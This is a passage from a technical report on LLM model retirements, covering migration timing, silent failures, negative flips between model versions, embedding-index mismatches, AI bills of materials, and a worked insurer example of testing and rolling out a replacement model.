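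This precision is somewhat misleading because the statistical model draws on many commits but only about a dozen retirements, and every commit about the same retirement has the same notice period. When Kim compared whole retirements, the correlation was −0.53, with a 6 per cent probability of seeing one at least that strong by chance. The Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, had by far the longest notice and the fewest late migrations. Developers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead. Without that case, the table gives only modest support for longer notice.

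A firm shutdown date may also affect when developers migrate. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers made a fairly steady 23 to 29 migration commits a week from February to July, with no rush around either date. After three of Anthropic's retirements, weekly migrations rose to 25 times their earlier level. Kim could not tell whether the Gemini migrations showed no rush because Google had switched the model off gradually or because fewer of the sampled projects depended on it.

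### Errors, silent failures and the Golden Retriever

The simplest failure is a model-not-found error. One developer reported that an application still found people to contact but failed every time it tried to draft a message.

Changing the model name in the code does not always repair the application, because the new model may reject settings that the old one accepted. About 7.5 per cent of the commits mentioned changes to such settings. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra does not support custom temperature values. A developer who had set the temperature to zero for more consistent answers must therefore remove the setting and check how much the answers now vary.

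The readers found silent failures, which are harder to notice, in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or 8 per cent. In these applications, an exception handler (code that runs when something goes wrong) caught the provider's error and supplied a substitute, such as an apology, an empty result or demonstration data. One application that identified dog breeds always answered "Golden Retriever", so it would have appeared to work if a developer had tested it with a picture of that breed. Cloudflare's older proxy had a similar problem when it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, but zero was outside the normal range. "Golden Retriever" is an ordinary answer, so a developer would have to test pictures of several different dogs to find the fault.

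Pinning to a dated name was rarely the direct cause. The two readers agreed that it was the cause in 6 of 118 migrations, but they often disagreed on this question, and Kim treats the figure as a minimum.

### How much work a migration takes

Most migrations were small. The typical one changed two files, but the amount of code depended heavily on what the application did with the model:

| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added | Made after shutdown |
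|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent that uses tools | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Searches stored documents for the model | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The last row is based on only 62 commits. In the manually checked sample, the three heavier types had medians of 224 to 411 added lines, so 693 may be too high. Replacing a fine-tuned model takes extra work because the model depends on its original checkpoint, and its owner has to train a replacement.

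In 94 per cent of migrations, developers had to edit program code because they had written the model's name there instead of in a separate settings file. Only 3 per cent of migrations were in programs that already had a layer for switching between models. These migrations needed a median of 20 added lines. The layer makes switching easier but does not alert developers that a switch is due, and 70 per cent of these migrations were still late.

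Of the developers who named a new model, only 8 per cent switched to another provider. Only 4.5 per cent of all the matched commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression test. Most developers apparently got the application running again without recording any comparison of its answers before and after the change.

### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire several models on 23 October, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1 and o3-mini. The list had 17 entries, six of them for fine-tuned models. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported on 27 October that OpenAI had retired the models. By mid-November they were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns.

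Neither source reports how many applications stopped working, and Kim finished collecting data before the shutdown. The best guide is four earlier OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, in which between 59 and 97 per cent of the recorded changes came late. Many developers therefore probably missed the October date too.

The announcement caused some confusion. In *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one reader pointed out that the e-mail listed the alias "gpt-4-turbo" but not the dated snapshot behind it. Developers who had pinned the snapshot had to guess whether it would be shut down too. OpenAI's documentation later listed both. The e-mail also gave an October date for a GPT-4 preview that had already shut down in March.

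Owners of fine-tuned models had the least room to adapt. OpenAI advised those using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano to move to GPT-5.4 nano. On 1 October, three weeks before the shutdown, it announced that GPT-5.4 nano would also retire, on 1 April 2027. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers cannot start new training jobs. Owners who want to repeat the old training on a new model will then have to do it elsewhere or make a separate arrangement with OpenAI.

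### How a better average hides regressions

Suppose the railway firm uses a model to sort passengers' complaints, and staff have already sorted 1,000 of them by hand. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 930. The firm would probably accept the update, but the totals conceal changes in both directions:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
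| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The 40 cases that went from right to wrong are called negative flips, or regressions. The negative flip rate is their share of all 1,000 cases, or 4 per cent. The net gain of 30 cases is the 70 improvements minus the 40 regressions.

The firm can learn very little about the number of regressions from the two averages. The new model makes 70 errors, so it could have anywhere from 0 to 70 negative flips and still score 93 per cent. If the two models made their errors independently, the expected number would be 63 (90 per cent of 70). The firm has to compare the models case by case to find the actual number.

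In 2019 Gagan Bansal and co-authors proposed a compatibility score, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. Here it is 860 ÷ 900, or 95.6 per cent. Unlike the flip rate, it leaves out cases that the old model got wrong. If the old model had been right only 500 times and the new one had got 40 of those cases wrong, the flip rate would still be 4 per cent, but the compatibility score would fall to 92 per cent.

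Bansal and co-authors studied people who learn from experience when to trust a model. A clerk at the railway firm may have stopped checking refund claims after noticing that the old model never misread them. If most of the 40 regressions are refund claims, the clerk will pass on the new errors, and passengers could be worse off even though the new model is more accurate.

Companies can score different qualities separately. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) does this with correctness, refusals and style for a service that handles 5.3 million interactions a month. But each score is still an average and can hide changes in individual responses.

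### Telling regressions from chance

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. If both versions get a complaint right 80 per cent of the time, a single run of each will show a negative flip in 16 per cent of comparisons (0.8 × 0.2), although the new version is no less accurate.

To deal with this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put each of 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. When they shuffled the answers between versions at random, the procedure almost never found a change, so luck is a poor explanation for the results:

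| Update | Test | Change in average, points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
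| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher on average than GPT-5.4 on all three tests, but it did reliably worse on 5 to 8 per cent of the questions. These rates would probably be lower for routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often got the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. They left out several popular tests that had become too easy to show much change.

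The result in the last row also depends on how strictly the answers are marked. The test's official marking program has a strict mode and a loose mode, which ignores certain differences in formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 in strict mode but only 0.04 points below it in loose mode. A program that expects an exact format would therefore fail more often with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though a person reading the answers might see no decline.

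### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

An earlier dispute was also about how answers were marked. In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In their first results, its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many people took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

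Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the first test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would therefore score 100 per cent and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, though neither could recognise a prime. GPT-4 had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". When Chen and co-authors added numbers that were not prime, the drop was smaller, from 84 to 51 per cent. In the programming test, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these as errors without checking whether the code inside was correct.

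The critics were right that the figures did not measure a loss of ability, but the extra marks would still have broken an application that ran the model's code directly. Both GPT-4 versions are long out of date, and the study now matters mainly as early evidence that a provider's update can change behaviour that applications rely on.

### Grading search results with successive models

Companies increasingly use one model to grade the output of another system, and a change in the grader can look like a change in the system it grades. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested this with search results in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They had models grade how well a passage answered a query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human judges. They kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model.

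They tried two prompts. UMBRELA describes the criteria and asks for a grade directly. EXAM breaks each query into several questions, has the model rate how well the passage answers each one, and works out the grade from the ratings. A regression is a passage that the old model graded exactly as the humans did and the new model did not:

| Update | Regressions with UMBRELA | Regressions with EXAM |
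|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% | 11.5% |

The more structured prompt was less stable for the Gemini update and much more stable for the GPT one, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that was stable through one update will be stable through the next. Yu and colleagues suggest that EXAM's many steps give a small change more chances to alter the grade, while its explicit questions limit the effect of a large shift in the model's general judgement. This would explain both results, but they did not test it separately.

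The Gemini Flash Lite results also show how a better average can hide new errors. Version 3.5 agreed with the human judges more often than version 3.1, but with UMBRELA it got 5.7 per cent of cases wrong that 3.1 had got right. Returning to an old model can cause even more regressions. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 caused them in 6.7 per cent of cases, and moving back caused them in 21.8 per cent.

Yu and colleagues describe some of these figures as shares of the old model's correct grades, but they must be shares of all the grades. GPT-4o mini's grades matched the humans' on 56 to 60 per cent of passages, depending on the collection, and GPT-5 mini's on 36 to 39 per cent. Losing 28 per cent of the correct grades would lower agreement by at most 17 points, but it fell by at least 20. As a share of all grades, 28 per cent means that GPT-5 mini misgraded nearly half of the passages its predecessor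 had graded correctly. The 5.7 per cent for Gemini Flash Lite likewise means a loss of about one correct grade in ten.

Some of the regressions may be due to chance. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini Flash runs three times on one collection and found that the averages hardly changed, but individual results can flip between two runs without changing the average, just as they can between two models. They also required an exact match with the human grade, though one person might reasonably give a 1 to a passage that another grades 2.

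To learn why the newer Gemini Flash models went wrong, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning, and checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. With UMBRELA, the most common fault, in 31 per cent of regressions, was giving too much weight to one word or detail. With EXAM, a third of regressions came from grading slightly relevant passages as irrelevant. In another 18 per cent, the model reasoned correctly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning, which would go unnoticed in an application that stores only the grade.

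### Training a model to keep old right answers

Providers can try to reduce regressions during training. Bansal and co-authors added a penalty for errors on cases that the old model had got right. In a simplified form, training then minimises

E + λN

where E is the number of errors, N is the number that are new, and λ sets how much extra a new error costs. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training.

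Suppose the railway firm can choose between two new models for its 1,000 complaints:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 930 | 920 |
| Errors (E) | 70 | 80 |
| Negative flips (N) | 40 | 15 |
| Old errors corrected | 70 | 35 |
| E + λN with λ = 1 | 110 | 95 |

Ordinary training selects A. Training with the penalty selects B when λ is above 0.4, the value at which both models score 86. B gets ten fewer answers right than A because it corrects half as many of the old model's errors, giving up 35 improvements to avoid 25 regressions. This may be a good trade if clerks rely on the old model's right answers, but a poor one if the firm updated the model to fix its errors.

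If developers train the new model to imitate all of the old model's answers, it can also learn the old model's mistakes. They can avoid this by penalizing differences only in cases the old model got right, but they then need to know the right answers. For language models, Xu and Wu credit Echterhoff and colleagues with a training method aimed specifically at negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

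In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried a repair that needs no training. They took two related models and copied selected layers from the one that did better on a task into the other. In one test of 50 mathematics problems, the newer Phi-3.5-mini solved 8 and the older Phi-3-mini solved 15. With 64 layers from the older model, the newer one solved 13. The test was small, and this was the best of five attempts with different numbers of layers. They did not report which problems the altered model newly got wrong, so the method may cause flips of its own.

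All these methods require access to the model's weights, so developers who can reach a model only through an API depend on the provider to apply them.

### Vectors from two models in one index

A search system can fail after a model change even if the new model is better at every task. Many applications search for documents by meaning instead of exact words. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, and the application stores the vectors in an index. When a user enters a query, the model turns it into a vector too, and the application looks for the documents whose vectors point in the most similar direction.

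If the old and new models produce vectors of different lengths, the calculation fails and somebody notices. If the lengths match, it still runs, but the same position in the two vectors can have unrelated meanings.

Suppose the railway firm's old model turns each text into two numbers, the first for prices and the second for delays. The firm stores the ticket price page as (1, 0), the page on refunds for late trains as (0.6, 0.8) and the live delays page as (0, 1). A passenger asks what a ticket costs, and the model turns the question into (0.96, 0.28). All these vectors have length 1, so the similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For the question and the refund page, this is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80.

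The new model understands the question equally well but puts delays first and prices second, so it produces (0.28, 0.96):

| Page | Old index, old query | Old index, new query | New index, new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket prices | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Refunds for late trains | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Live delays | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

Each model works correctly with its own vectors, but when the new model's query is run against the old model's index, the passenger who asked about prices gets the live delays page. That page scores 0.96, the same as the right page used to, so an alarm for low scores would not go off.

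An index that contains vectors from both models can also return the wrong page. If the firm has recalculated only the price page, that page is now stored as (0, 1), the same as the old vector for live delays. Both pages score 0.96 for the new query, so the passenger may get either. Errors will appear and disappear as the recalculation proceeds, depending on which pages a query concerns.

In this example, swapping the two numbers would repair every old vector. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers and also differ in which texts they rate as similar, so a conversion between them is usually only approximate. But a mismatch between them may be easier to detect. If the two models' directions are unrelated, the similarity between an old vector and a new one is typically around 1/√d for vectors of d numbers, or about 0.03 when d is 1,536. The best scores would then drop sharply, but the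 application would still return its ten closest matches without an error, so somebody would have to be watching the scores to notice.

The reliable remedy is to recalculate every vector with the new model in a separate index and switch queries to that index once it is complete. Pinterest's version labels for advertisements serve the same purpose. Kim's count of 155 added lines of code for applications that search documents does not include the work of reprocessing the whole collection. The firm also needs the original documents, because it cannot calculate a new vector from the old one alone.

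OpenAI's April 2026 e-mail briefly alarmed developers with stored embeddings, because it appeared to list the embedding model "text-embedding-3-small" for retirement. A correction at the top of *Deprecation notice* states that OpenAI is not retiring it. One developer there argued that embedding models should have a long life and a year's notice. The request is reasonable, since replacing a chat model may only require changing a name, while replacing an embedding model also requires recomputing every stored embedding.

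## How to check a model or component before reusing it

Suppose an insurer has a fine-tuned model that reads customers' e-mails and sends each to the right department. It works well, so the claims office wants one too. The insurer trains a copy further on past claims to sort claims into two queues. A program pays claims in the "pay" queue, and a person reads those in the "assess" queue. A year later the provider retires the base model that both versions were built on, and the insurer has to replace it.

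### Listing what the model takes for granted

The insurer begins by writing down the e-mail model's operating assumptions, with the facts about claims beside them:

| | E-mails | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Nearly all under 1,000 tokens, where the program cuts them off | Often 3,000 tokens, with the amount near the end |
| Amounts | Rarely affect the choice of department | Help decide the queue, and may be in pounds or euros |
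| Volume | 500 a day, fairly steady | 1,000 a day, and several times as many after a storm |
| Who notices a mistake | The department that gets the wrong e-mail | For a wrong payment, possibly nobody |

The e-mail programmers can fill in the left column, but only claims staff can fill in the right one, so they need to complete the table together. For each difference, they ask what the system will do when the old assumption is false. A storm will cause delays that everyone notices. The length limit is more dangerous, because the model will read only the first third of a claim and choose a queue without reporting an error. The last row affects how accurate the model has to be, since staff used to correct its mistakes by forwarding misdirected e-mails.

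### Recording the model's ancestry

The insurer also records the base model's dated version, the fine-tuning data, the tokenizer, the prompt and settings such as temperature. If someone later finds a defect in the base model, staff can check whether the claims model may have inherited it.

Two standards offer a format for this, and both extend the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. One of them, SPDX, is developed under the Linux Foundation and gained profiles (sets of fields) for AI models and datasets in 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the working group considered 103 fields and kept 36. The group made few of them compulsory, because most organisations do not keep detailed records and would not adopt a standard that required them. It left configuration and deployment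 for a later version, although the Claude failures of 2025 showed how much both can matter. SPDX's *AI* page lists two rules for conforming to the AI profile, both about licences, so a record can apparently conform without mentioning the model's limitations.

The other standard is CycloneDX. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7, which has a "pedigree" field for the models a model was derived from. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* shows how to fill it in for a variant of Llama 3.2, with Meta's original as the ancestor. The example gives a version for the variant but not for the ancestor, and the insurer would need the ancestor's version to tell which weights it had inherited.

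The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an AI record should contain. The list includes a model's predecessor, known limitations, input and output properties, and a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The insurer cannot access the weights on its provider's computers, so it should enter the hash as unknown. The group warns that a record alone does not make a system secure, and it recommends connecting the record to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

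### How complete the records are

A team that downloads an open checkpoint may find little information about it to record. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated CycloneDX records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The records scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. Only 39 per cent listed a dataset and 17 per cent listed technical limitations. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful, and a program that checks only whether a field is filled in would accept the others too.

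Some of the gaps probably come from the tool that generated the records. It found no intended use or performance metric for any of the models, which is unlikely to be right for so many popular ones. Model pages may therefore contain more information than the scores reflect. A research paper is a useful sign that a model's limitations are documented. Of the models with both a paper and a named dataset, 49 per cent stated limitations, compared with 7 per cent of those with neither.

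A model's ancestry is also poorly documented. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's base model field is optional and unverified, and that an earlier study found no documented parent for more than 60 per cent of models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 30 per cent of 1.9 million models named a base model, though some of the others were presumably trained from scratch. Where the record is missing or doubtful, a developer can compare the model's weights with those of possible parents, because fine-tuned weights often still resemble the originals. *modelDNA* does this using samples of the weights. Its method is designed to miss some links rather than report false ones, so failing to find a parent is weak evidence that there isn't one.

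### Testing the whole system on claims

The insurer runs 400 past claims through the whole system, from the scanner to the payment program, with real payments switched off. It knows the correct queue for each claim and left all of them out of the training data. The system sorts 285 of the 300 short claims correctly (95 per cent) but only 70 of the 100 long ones. The 1,000-token limit causes the lower accuracy on long claims. The overall accuracy of 89 per cent would have hidden this problem. Testing the model alone on complete claims would also have missed it, because the system shortens the text before the model receives it.

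Programmers raise the limit and test the long claims again. They also test a claim with no amount, one in euros and one that a customer sent twice, because a random sample may contain none of these.

Before automatic payments begin, the insurer adds a separate program that limits payments to £1,000 per claim and £50,000 per day. The program takes the amounts from the payment instructions and keeps its own total. On a normal day the system pays 150 claims averaging £200, a total of £30,000. If the model starts sending every claim to "pay", the limit caps the loss at £50,000 a day. After a storm, genuine claims will reach the limit too, and customers will have to wait until a manager raises it.

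### Comparing the old and new models

When the provider announces the base model's retirement, the insurer fine-tunes a replacement. To look for regressions (also called negative flips), it runs both models on 300 recent claims drawn at random. A regression can occur only where the models choose different queues, so staff need to read only those claims. If the models disagree on 24 claims and each takes two minutes to read, the review takes 48 minutes. Suppose the new model is right on all 24.

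Let p be the true share of claims on which the new model regresses. The chance that one random claim is not a regression is 1 − p, and the chance that n claims contain none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which also gave the 3/m limit for code that has run without failing. With 300 clean claims, the insurer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the regression rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were exactly 1 per cent, only about one in 20 such samples would be clean. At 1,000 claims a day, a rate just below 1 per cent would mean almost ten new mistakes daily. If staff find one regression among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and if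 they find two, it rises to 2.1 per cent.

The rule assumes that the sample resembles the claims the model will receive. If all 300 date from June, they reveal little about burst pipes in January. If 100 of them describe the same hailstorm in nearly the same words, they provide much less evidence than 100 separate events. The overall figure can also hide a weak spot. If only six of the 300 are flood claims, six clean results support no more than "below 39 per cent" for floods. (For so few cases, 3/n is too rough, and the figure comes from the full equation.)

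Repeated testing also weakens the result. If the team keeps adjusting the prompt and retesting it on the same claims until all of them pass, it has fitted the prompt to those claims. Using a fresh sample each time only partly solves this. If ten versions each have a true regression rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one shows no regressions in its sample of 300 claims is about 40 per cent. The insurer should therefore choose its final version and then test it once on new claims.

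A test that finds no errors is also weaker evidence if the check misses some. For applications that write free text, almost every pair of answers differs, so companies often use a model to grade them. Casey and colleagues found that their best automatic grader marked an estimated 37.5 per cent of wrong answers as correct on their company's own questions. A grader like this would detect only 62.5 per cent of regressions, so 300 cases with none detected would support a regression rate below 1.6 per cent instead of below 1 per cent. The estimate came from only 14 wrong answers, so the grader's true error rate could easily be higher.

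### What two companies did

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, Tursio, moved a search tool to new models. The tool turns plain-English questions into database queries, making an average of 33 model calls per question. Its prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k, but only 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview and 98 per cent on GPT-4.1. Both newer models misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a time. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find" that the program could not interpret. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview anyway, then had to move again when OpenAI retired it with three months' notice.

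For later migrations, the company collected 110 questions based on real use, including some that had caused failures before. Engineers run these on a new model, use the provider's guide to rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. Then they run the older regression tests. GPT-4.1 passed every test with the new prompts, some of which had grown from a few lines to a page.

This is good evidence that the rewriting repaired known failures. It does not support a 3/n estimate, because the engineers picked the questions deliberately and kept changing the prompts until they passed. The new prompt that Tursio published also has a mistake in two of its three worked examples, which require dates no earlier than 2018 and no later than 2009, so no record can match.

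Casey and colleagues had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service for call centres. Eleven models had passed their company's checks on privacy, licensing and cost. They rejected two that could not reliably produce the required format, three that were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one that was too slow. They chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Nova 2 Lite for questions that involve files. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate candidate, but it cost more and was unavailable in some regions.

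On the company's own questions, Qwen3-32B's share of correct answers was an estimated 9.8 percentage points higher than the old model's, with a 90 per cent range of 4 to 16 points. The range is wide because the test had few questions (51 according to the text, though the percentages fit a set of 94). People graded 146 answers to check how reliable the automatic graders were. They then dropped one public test set because it had produced too few wrong answers for this check.

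Unlike Tursio, they found no clear benefit from rewriting the prompt. This may be because Tursio's program needs exact column names and operators, while a call-centre answer can be worded in many ways. The insurer can save effort by trying its old prompt on the new model first.

### Switching over and back

The insurer uses a feature flag to send 5 per cent of claims, or about 50 a day, to the new model. The program stores the model's version with every decision, so staff can count how many claims the new model has handled, in total and by type, instead of trusting the setting. Flood claims come on a separate form, which the program reads with separate code. They make up one claim in 50, so the new model receives about one a day. Staff add some old flood claims to make sure this code has run several times before they increase the new model's share of claims.

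During the trial they also practise going back by returning all claims to the old model for an hour and checking that it can continue with claims the new one has started. If the new version stores data in a different form, they must first update the old one to read it, as in any staged format change.

The insurer can roll back only until the provider shuts down the old base model, so it plans to finish the switch several weeks before the shutdown. After the shutdown, its fallback is to send every claim to the assessors, which gives them about 150 extra claims a day. It also tries this fallback for a day. A named team owns the flag, because an individual may leave, and must delete it by the shutdown date.

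### Whether to remove unused code

The claims program still contains a function, left over from the e-mail version, that sends customers an automatic reply. The claims office does not use it, but a setting can turn it on.

Engineers have good reasons to disagree about whether to remove unused code. The SEC criticised Knight Capital for leaving Power Peg on its servers. But Anthropic's engineers exposed a hidden compiler fault when they removed a workaround they thought they no longer needed. The Ariane 5 project probably kept its alignment function for fear of a similar surprise, and that function's failure led to the loss of the rocket.

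A rough calculation can compare the risk of keeping the old code with the risk of removing it. Let a be the yearly chance that someone turns the code on by accident, T the number of years the program will stay in service, and r the chance that removing the code breaks something. If both accidents would do equal damage, removal is safer when a × T is greater than r. If a is 0.5 per cent and T is ten years, the chance of accidental use is about 5 per cent, so removal is safer if r is below that. If the insurer plans to replace the whole program in six months, the chance falls to 0.25 per cent, and leaving the code alone is probably better.

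Nobody knows a or r precisely, and the two kinds of failure rarely do equal damage. A mistake in removing code tends to appear soon after the change, while engineers are watching and can undo it. Accidental use may come years later, when nobody remembers what the code does. This favours removal wherever engineers can test the surrounding functions and restore the old version quickly. The case for removal is strongest when outside data can trigger the code, as a customer's order did at Knight.

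Keeping dormant code makes more sense than removing it if the code is an emergency function. Operators should then test it regularly. Keeping it also makes sense if engineers cannot undo the removal, or if they cannot find out why the code is there and have no test that would show what depends on it. Engineers who keep the code should not reuse its flag for anything else.

The insurer can also remove the function in two stages. It first makes the setting do nothing and records every attempt to use it. If it records none in a year that includes a storm season and the annual accounts, programmers delete the code. They could still miss a use that occurs only every five years, but they have much better evidence than at the start that the function is unused.

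### What the procedure costs

The insurer might need about 12 working days the first time: two for the list of assumptions, half a day for the ancestry record, three for the test on claims, three for the payment limit, one for the comparison, and two or three for the release and rollback. The next replacement should take less time because it can reuse the test and the limit. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and its new method cut this to a couple of weeks. Casey and colleagues write that retirements affect each of their products about once a year, and their company has more than a dozen. At Tursio's faster pace, one team handling 12 products in turn would spend nearly half the year on migrations. Neither company reports its costs in money or staff hours.

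A small team can keep a text file of names, versions and dates instead of a formal SPDX or CycloneDX record, unless a customer or regulator requires the standard format. Even a large company will have to fill in much of a formal record by hand. In an industrial trial that Rajbahadur and colleagues describe, automatic tools filled in only 40 per cent of the fields for outside models. A team that sorts items into categories can also read the disagreements itself instead of using an automatic grader.

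A gradual release helps little in an office that receives 20 claims a day. If the new model handles 5 per cent of them, it gets one claim a day, and a sample of 300 takes ten months. The office can instead run both models on every claim, act only on the old model's output, and have 300 comparisons after 15 days.

Even a small team should list the assumptions, test the whole system on real claims and keep a way to return to the previous system. These steps require little more than a few days and some old files. The team can postpone the payment limit while a person approves every payment, but must add it before the program starts paying claims by itself.
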